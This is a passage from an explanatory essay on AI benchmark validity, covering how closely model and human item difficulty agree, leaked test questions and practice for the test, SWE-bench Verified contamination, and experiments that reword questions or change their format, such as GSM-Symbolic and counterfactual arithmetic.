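Models were shown each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it. Their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. Difficulty calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' results even less well. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models.

Other studies measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) does this for medical licensing questions and for the PANCE, the American exam for physician assistants. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses the same measure for reading tests. *RIDE* (2025) compares models' accuracy on contest mathematics with human ratings of difficulty.

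| Source | Questions | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, models' estimates | Medical, English reading and SAT | 0.28 on average |
| *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* | Medical licensing | up to 0.33 |
| The same | PANCE | up to 0.39 |
| *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* | Intermediate English reading | 0.32 to 0.56 |
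| *RIDE* | Contest mathematics | about 0.52 |

The reading result is the best in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*; the correlations on American national school tests were low. So the two orders agree somewhat, but far too little to use one in place of the other.

Part of the weakness comes from the measurements. A single model's right and wrong answers are a crude measure of difficulty, especially when the model gets nearly everything right. On the PANCE, the best correlation fell to 0.27 when it was based on right and wrong answers instead of probabilities. The range of difficulty probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues used questions ranging from trivial sums to 100-digit ones, and human difficulty predicted errors well. An exam board leaves out questions that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, and the remaining questions are harder to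 rank consistently by difficulty.

### Testing chatbots and students item by item

A correlation does not reveal which questions cause the mismatch. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for them directly. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test and from over 4,800 people to 40 quantitative questions in a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots 20 times each on both papers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each question they fitted

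logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where R is the score on all the other questions and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from zero, the question favours one group among test takers with equal scores elsewhere. If β₃ does, the size of the advantage changes with ability.

This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, most of the false alarms came from three questions that barely separated strong students from weak ones, one of which was among the ten flagged when the method compared chatbots with people.

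Students got 71% of the chemistry questions right and the chatbots 76%, but students' scores on individual questions were almost unrelated to the chatbots'. The rank correlation between the two sets of question scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.05. On a question about conservation of mass, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot answers were right. On two questions about diagrams of particles in solution, the students scored 92% and 97%, and the chatbots 48% and 67%. In another question, gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions", from which a chemist would infer that the volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas. Students got it right 78% of the time and chatbots 37%.

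Two chemistry specialists who reviewed the flagged questions concluded that the chatbots did well where a formal rule settles the answer and avoided traps based on common student misconceptions, but did badly with diagrams, implied meanings and long calculations. Half of the chatbots were older versions, such as GPT-4o, so newer models may not share all these weaknesses. The 120 answer sheets came from only six models, which is a much smaller sample than 120 students. The method depends on the score on the other questions measuring ability equally well in both groups, which is doubtful when nearly half of the questions seem to function differently for chatbots and students.

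In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Vietnam's school-leaving papers and ranked 18 whole exams by average human mark and by each model's mark. None of the eight correlations between the human and model rankings was statistically significant, and the correlation for the open model Qwen3.5-27B was 0.04. The 2025 mathematics exam was the hardest for people, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen got full marks. The rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.86.

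Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a relation, since an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.5. The human averages also come from different groups. Nearly all of the 1.13 million candidates sat mathematics in 2025, but only 481,293 sat history, so an average mark partly reflects who took the subject. Still, the perfect mathematics score suggests that an exam most people do badly on need not be hard for a model.

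The item-level evidence suggests that a person and a model with the same total score have often answered different questions correctly, and that human failure rates are a poor guide to which questions a model will miss. This undermines the use of a human percentile as a measure of a model's general ability. It does not prove that a model lacks skills the exam leaves out, such as working with clients. A model could be excellent or hopeless with clients whether or not its pattern of answers resembles that of people.

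### What exams can still do

Many uses of exams don't involve people. A developer choosing between two models can give both the same exam, and questions about the rules of evidence are a fairly direct test of whether the models have learned those rules. The high correlation between Qwen and GPT-5.5 suggests that models tend to score low on the same exams, which makes it more reasonable to place them on a common scale. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same standard of invariance to comparisons between models when they concern a construct such as reasoning.

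Defenders of exam scores can also point out that exams are imperfect for people. Heaven concedes that they don't always reflect students' true abilities and that they favour people who are good at exams. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about subject knowledge also applies to human lawyers. It can look unfair to accept the bar exam for people but criticise it once a machine passes.

*What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay from the school writing assessment company No More Marking, answers this charge of moving the goalposts. Testers also disqualify a person who saw the paper the night before, however high the mark, because the score no longer supports the usual conclusions. This is a good answer to the charge of double standards. It also means that exam scores can become useful for models again if someone shows what they predict, as examiners can do for people by tracking those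 who pass. The essay suggests a probationary period in which the model does the job for a few months.

The mismatch may also shrink as models improve. Errors on easy questions should become rarer, and models already make few errors on many exams. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, neither now its company's latest model, averaged 9.67 and 9.64 out of 10 on the Vietnamese papers and got full marks on eight of the eighteen. There is also some evidence that models can reproduce the human order of difficulty. *RankLLM* (2026) derives difficulty from the answers of a pool of models and finds 90% agreement with the consensus of 20 people about which of two questions is harder. But the pool had to include both weak and strong models, as pools of similar-sized models reached only 39% to 64%. The 20 people also judged the questions' difficulty rather than sitting an exam.

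Greater capability has not by itself brought models closer to people in this respect. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 estimated how difficult students find questions less accurately than GPT-4.1 did, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.44. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores, but models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. Item-by-item comparison relies on such errors, so it will have less evidence to use as they disappear.

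## Experiments on leaked questions and practice for the test

A correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning if the model has seen the question before. For example, a school test might include this problem: "Maria bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls every day. How many rolls does she bake in a week?" A model could have had help with it in four ways. Its training data may include this exact problem and its answer, 336. The data may include the same problem reworded or translated. A model that can search the web during the test may find a page with the answer. Or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar word problems, even if this one was not among them.

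Contamination means that test items or close copies of them are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. It includes paraphrased items and answers found online. Practice on similar problems is called training on the test task. This is not against the rules, but it can distort comparisons between models as much as contamination can.

### How developers search for copies

OpenAI's check of the GPT-4 exams is a simple example of how developers look for test questions in training data. The company removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and digits. It then picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in a training document. It discarded the contaminated questions and recalculated the score.

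Without spaces and symbols, the question about Maria is 63 characters long. It contains only 14 different stretches of 50 characters, and all of them include the words "every day". A training document with "each day" instead would never match, even if the rest of the question were identical and the answer followed.

The search is less likely to miss a copy of a longer question. If a question has 1,000 characters and the copy differs in a single seven-letter word, the search misses the copy only when all three stretches overlap that word, which happens about once in 5,000 times. But a paraphrase changes words throughout, and a translation shares hardly any long stretch with the original, so the search misses both, whatever the question's length. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. Its search found no bar exam questions, so verbatim copies in the training data are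 unlikely, but the data could still contain paraphrases.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how much leaked questions can raise a model's score. The team trained a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on rephrased test questions that ordinary text matching does not catch. According to a companion post on the model-ranking site Arena, the model scored 85.9 on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4, then the leading model.

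Developers can also compare the meanings of training documents and test questions. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It retrieves the training documents closest to each test question, and a strong language model judges whether any of them contains the same question in different words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that combines exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. It covered 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs. Running the same check on all the web text used to train a large model would take far more computation.

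Overlap between test and training text does not always raise a score. *HRM-Text* (2026) grouped test items by how much of their text also appeared in the training data, from under 20% ("clean") to 80% or more ("dirty"), and compared the scores. The result can depend on how long a match must be to count. For the larger model, overlap had a significant effect on one reading benchmark when matches of 13 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counted, but not when 20 were required.

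Only someone with the training data can run these searches, and most companies keep theirs private. Outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in how a model behaves.

### A new test to match an old one

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the school word problems in GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. But any model would do worse if the new problems were harder, so the researchers worked hard to match the difficulty.

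Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new problems that took that many steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer didn't match. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed 170 of these so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models are less accurate with large numbers.

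The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. Nineteen people trying to pick out the one new problem from five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because such models solve very few of these problems.

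Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 1,205 questions is about 1.2 points, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of 8. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap.

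A gap does not prove that questions leaked. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that it learned the correct reasoning indirectly, from a second model that graded its steps during training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but hardly any gap. A developer can also create a gap without any leak by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

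When a model does equally well on both sets, memorised answers cannot explain much of its score. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower on the new problems, solved more than half of them. The comparison cannot detect practice, though, because a model trained on many school word problems should do well on both sets.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Using questions that already have dates takes less work. A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so they cannot include questions written later. In their 2023 essay on GPT-4 and professional exams, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September that year but none from after 12 September. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, records when each problem appeared, so anyone can compare a model's scores on problems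 from before and after its cutoff. In its creators' 2024 tests, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode had published from September 2023 onwards.

Contest organizers don't match the difficulty of problems from month to month, so models may score lower on later problems because those problems are harder. Testing several models with different training cutoffs helps distinguish this from leakage. If the problems became harder in September, every model should do worse from then on, but if leakage explains the drop, each model should do worse after its own cutoff.

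*AntiLeakBench* (2024) applies the method to facts. A program writes questions about facts that changed at known times and sorts them into intervals of two months or less around the models' cutoffs. A drop in scores after the cutoff is harder to interpret here, because a model cannot know facts newer than its training data. Unless the test supplies those facts, the model should do worse on them even if nothing leaked.

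Recent mathematics contests are popular for comparing models' scores on older and newer tests, but they have few questions. The AIME has only 30 a year. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 7 points for one year and about 10 for the difference between two years. A drop from 90% on an old paper to 75% on a new one may therefore be due to chance.

### Adding test questions to the training data

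The methods so far start with a finished model. Other researchers train models themselves so they can control how often the test appears in the data. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems and their solutions. Ten or fewer copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to the maximum.

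The team then reworded the problems or changed their numbers, and scores fell back to practically zero, the level of the uncontaminated models. These small models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it. Their recall was also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls the randomness with which models usually choose each token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One odd token can disrupt the recall of a memorised solution, and the longest solutions were affected most.

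A hundred copies of the test is a very large amount for models of this size. At about 1.4 million tokens each, the copies equal a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. They would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that more fresh text weakens the effect. But their larger models gained more from the same number of copies. In an experiment with seven benchmarks, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that models partly forget leaked answers as training continues, although the effect of 144 repetitions was still detectable at the end.

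Rewording wiped out all the gains here, whereas the model that Yang and colleagues trained on paraphrases did very well on the original questions. The difference may come from model size and question format. Their model had nearly 40 times as many parameters as the largest one in the MATH experiment, and bigger models may well carry over more from a leaked question to a reworded one. On MMLU, it also only had to choose among four options instead of writing out a solution.

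The researchers in these experiments choose how many copies of the test questions to put in the training data, so they can establish that leaks cause higher scores. The experiments don't measure how many copies a commercial model was trained on.

### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practice with 56 base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to chat. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to the main training data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

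A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' lead at equal computation.

They then gave every model the same additional training. The training for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the training for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics problems. As a check, they also gave some of the older models practice for the test and compared them with the same models without it.

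| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone could therefore produce a lead as large as the newer models', and their lead disappeared when all the models had equal practice. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for the lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

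The scores still rose steadily with computation after the practice, so the tests could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. So much extra training might have hidden these differences, much as an intensive course could bring weak and strong students to the same mark.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not blame developers for having models practise for tests. They compare it to the altitude training that runners did, and organisers allowed, before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. A company that wants word problems solved is right to prefer a model that has practised them. But practice makes scores misleading when people read them as a measure of general reasoning, or take a newer model's lead as a sign of broader progress. The models in this study are all from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since found more systematic ways to prepare models for tests. *Language Models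 Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and answers.

### Giving every model the same practice

The same group proposed equal practice as a general remedy. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried it with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. This is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a particular job, because a ranking on one task becomes a better guide to the ranking on another. It is less useful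 to someone who will use the model as it comes.

The remedy takes a lot of computing, since the study needed 1,464 separately trained model versions. The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions. Results can also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% with the dataset it practised on.

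Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then answers each test question many times. The training rewards answers that agree with the majority, so the model never gets the official answers. Models specially trained for mathematical reasoning had led the base model they came from by an average of 27 points, but after this training the lead almost vanished. Some models that had learned from the solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, which suggests that their extra training had taught them more than familiarity with the test.

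To check whether practising on the test questions themselves inflated scores, Wang and Heckel had models practise on one half of a test and scored them on the other. The results were nearly the same, so practising on those particular questions can't have helped much. The check would not detect an earlier leak, because the base model could already have memorised both halves of a public test.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

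Evidence of leaks in more recent models comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a report of a real bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and many developers reported scores on it when they announced new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting those scores.

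The bug reports and repairs are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for 15 turns on each task to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair from part of a task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the relevant code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the bug report and the repair when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 was given the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand.

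All three models had clearly seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It did find that faults in the benchmark made leaks matter more. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, could not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. One test, for example, required a function name that the task never mentioned. If a model without inside knowledge failed all the faulty tasks, it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further progress would then depend more and more on remembering details.

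GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included an option that the tests required but that was missing from the task description, and roughly which version of the Django web software had introduced it. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, so when a test is built from public software, it is hard to separate leaked answers from ordinary expertise.

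The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, on which the same questioning revealed fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find a test question online even if the question was never in its training data. This particularly affects deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write up what they find. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, can be found online. An agent that would get 70% of the questions right on its own could score 77.5% if it found the answers to a quarter of them, with no improvement in its medical reasoning.

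Doctors look things up and users want agents to do so too, but a test score can mislead when the agent finds the answer key, because patients' problems do not come with one. Questions can leak through search as well as through training, so even an old model can find a question that someone posted yesterday. Testers can block known benchmark pages or run the agent in a sealed environment, and they can publish its search history so that others can check which pages it opened. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines the possibility that search agents already know the answers and use the web only to confirm them, in which case a test of searching partly measures memory.

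### Hidden, refreshed and generated tests

Keeping a test secret prevents copies from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Secrecy is also rarely complete. To test commercial models, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the companies that run the models, and relied on those companies not to train on the problems. They kept some problems in reserve in case of a leak and promised to release the whole set by June 2025.

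Writing private questions is also expensive. The GSM1k team discarded 43% of the problems its writers produced, even though these were only school arithmetic. OpenAI now favours tests such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results, but it describes this approach as resource-intensive. A cheaper precaution for public tests is to put them behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it, but this works only if developers cooperate.

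Keeping a test secret does not stop it from becoming less useful. Bean and colleagues point out that when developers keep improving their methods against the same benchmark, they gradually fit the methods to it, even if they act in good faith. They recommend holding back some items for later comparisons. Auditors have separately tracked scores over time to study whether private tests stay useful for longer in practice.

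Replacing a test's questions regularly, as contests do every year, protects the test against old training data and allows the questions to be published afterwards. But someone has to keep writing new questions, and scores from different years are comparable only if the difficulty stays the same. GSM1k shows that matching the difficulty even once takes a lot of work.

Generated tests are the easiest to renew. A program can turn the question about Maria into thousands of others by changing the name and the numbers, and researchers also use such changes to test how robust a model's reasoning is. But Zhang, Da and colleagues note that variations on one problem cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A developer who knows the template can also generate practice questions from it, which would again give their model an advantage over models without the same practice. Outsiders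 cannot correct for this by retraining the leading commercial models, because the companies do not release them in full.

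## Experiments that reword questions or change the answer format

Rewriting the question about Maria and her rolls can replace a leaked question, and it can also help show what the score measures. If the new version requires the same ability but the model's score changes, then the score partly measured something else, such as familiarity with a phrase or a set of numbers.

| Version | Question | Answer |
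|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls every day. How many rolls does she bake in a week? | 336 |
| New name | Tomasz bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls every day. How many rolls does he bake in a week? | 336 |
| New numbers | Maria bakes 23 trays of 48 rolls every day. How many rolls does she bake in a week? | 7,728 |
| Irrelevant clause | Maria bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls every day, and 5 of the rolls are smaller than the rest. How many rolls does she bake in a week? | 336 |

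All four versions need the same two multiplications, but only the name change affects nothing else. The larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and the clause about small rolls may make a pupil wonder whether to count them. Most disputes about these experiments concern side effects like these.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 new problems from each template. This gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 problems, which they ran on 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and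 Llama3-8B both subtracted the small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

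Changing only the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

### Chance and larger numbers

The drop on new names and numbers is weaker evidence than it first appears. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the 100 original problems and averaged 82.1% on the new ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the original score runs from about 80% to 93%, so the difference could be luck. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful, because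 the original table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b the same scores on the new problems as their chat-trained versions, although the scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points. This looks like a copying error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact when they tested for significance. They now concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

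GSM-Symbolic also highlights that Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 parallel tests were about 15 points apart. Chance can explain this too. For a model that gets 82% of problems right, the standard deviation of the score on 100 independent problems is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically be about 17 points apart.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others:

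logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ

V is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the baseline for template t. The coefficient of interest, β₁, was significantly different from zero for eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms in each problem, which gives 1.7 for the original question about Maria and 3.0 for the version with new numbers. Once they allowed for this sum, β₁ was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

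The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example has the same problem. The answer to the original question was 14 bouncy balls, but the template only allows answers from 85 to 200. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, compared with its overall drop of 5.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two other models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, but that does not rule out errors in weaker models. GSM1k avoids this problem because its answers were matched in size to those of the original test.

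### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

All 25 models did significantly worse when questions included an irrelevant clause, so chance cannot explain the drop. However, the clause also makes the question longer and usually adds a number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects by adding harmless filler to the same templates. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so length was not the problem. Filler with a number lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the model reasoned in writing. Clauses that seemed relevant lowered it by about twice as much, so a stray number accounted for about half of the drop.

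A clause meant to be irrelevant can also be ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions for this test, so Opus wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and found only 117 that could not. On the questions with those clauses, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

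This is good evidence that recent models can ignore a plainly irrelevant remark, but it does not show that ambiguity caused the whole drop. A clause that misleads the tested models may also mislead the model that judges it, so the filter could have removed some of the fairest questions. For example, it rejected a remark that some goods cost €12 each "last month", which a careful pupil would ignore if the question was about today's price. A second model used as the filter accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops on the questions it kept were also indistinguishable from zero.

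Some of the original failures are also hard to excuse. One question asked what Liam should pay now and included the irrelevant detail that prices had been 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took 10% off. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed models eight example problems with correct solutions that left out a similar irrelevant detail. These examples should have made the task clear, but Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

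Newer tests suggest that ordinary rewording affects strong models less than it used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies graded changes to the same 100 problems and finds that stronger models largely handle changes in format and wording. However, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on harder, olympiad-style problems after changes such as renaming, rewording and added distractions, though these examples can't show how often this happens.

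### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of tasks rather than their wording, and called the results counterfactual tasks. In base 9, for instance, the number after 8 is written 10, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt. The team tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases and told it to think step by step. They also asked it which number follows a given one, to check that it understood each base.

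| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

The other ten tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programming language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

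Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but acknowledge that this is not always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Difficulty does not explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 did better in base 16, which has six extra digits, than in base 9 or 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so familiarity is a better explanation. The solved examples also closed much of the gap, so GPT-4 had more of the ability than its first scores showed. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

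*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic in base 10 and less common bases, with 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt succeeded on every base-10 addition, even with ten-digit numbers, but on average 40% of base-7 multiplications remained unsolved. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32, so testing a model only once can miss an ability it uses unreliably.

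Models trained to reason can still depend on familiar conditions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on questions whose premises contradicted what it had learned. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 made illegal moves in 33.8% of all positions but in at least 70% of the unfamiliar ones. It was running at its lowest reasoning setting, so these figures are weak evidence of what it can do when it reasons for longer.

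*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) matches difficulty more neatly. Its questions about family relationships share the same relations and final question, and differ only in how the relations are presented.

### Multiple-choice questions

A change of answer format can reveal how much the options help. If a model knows the answers to a share q of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its score is

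s = q + (1 − q) / 4

so a score of 70% means that it knows 60% of the answers. This correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. In practice it can often rule out an option or two, and the options may give clues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed models the options without the questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models beat the score they would have got by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 points.

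The order of the options can also affect scores. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found gaps of about 13 points or more between favourable and unfavourable orders. Testers can ask each question several times with the options shuffled and average the results. This removes the advantage of a lucky order but not the clues in the options.

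Removing the answer options also removes any clues they contain. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models write their own answers and used another model to compare them with the official ones. This marking agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and it changed the ranking of some models. A lower score without options does not prove that a model had been exploiting clues, because both people and models find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise it. Questions that ask "which of the following" need rewriting before their options can be removed.

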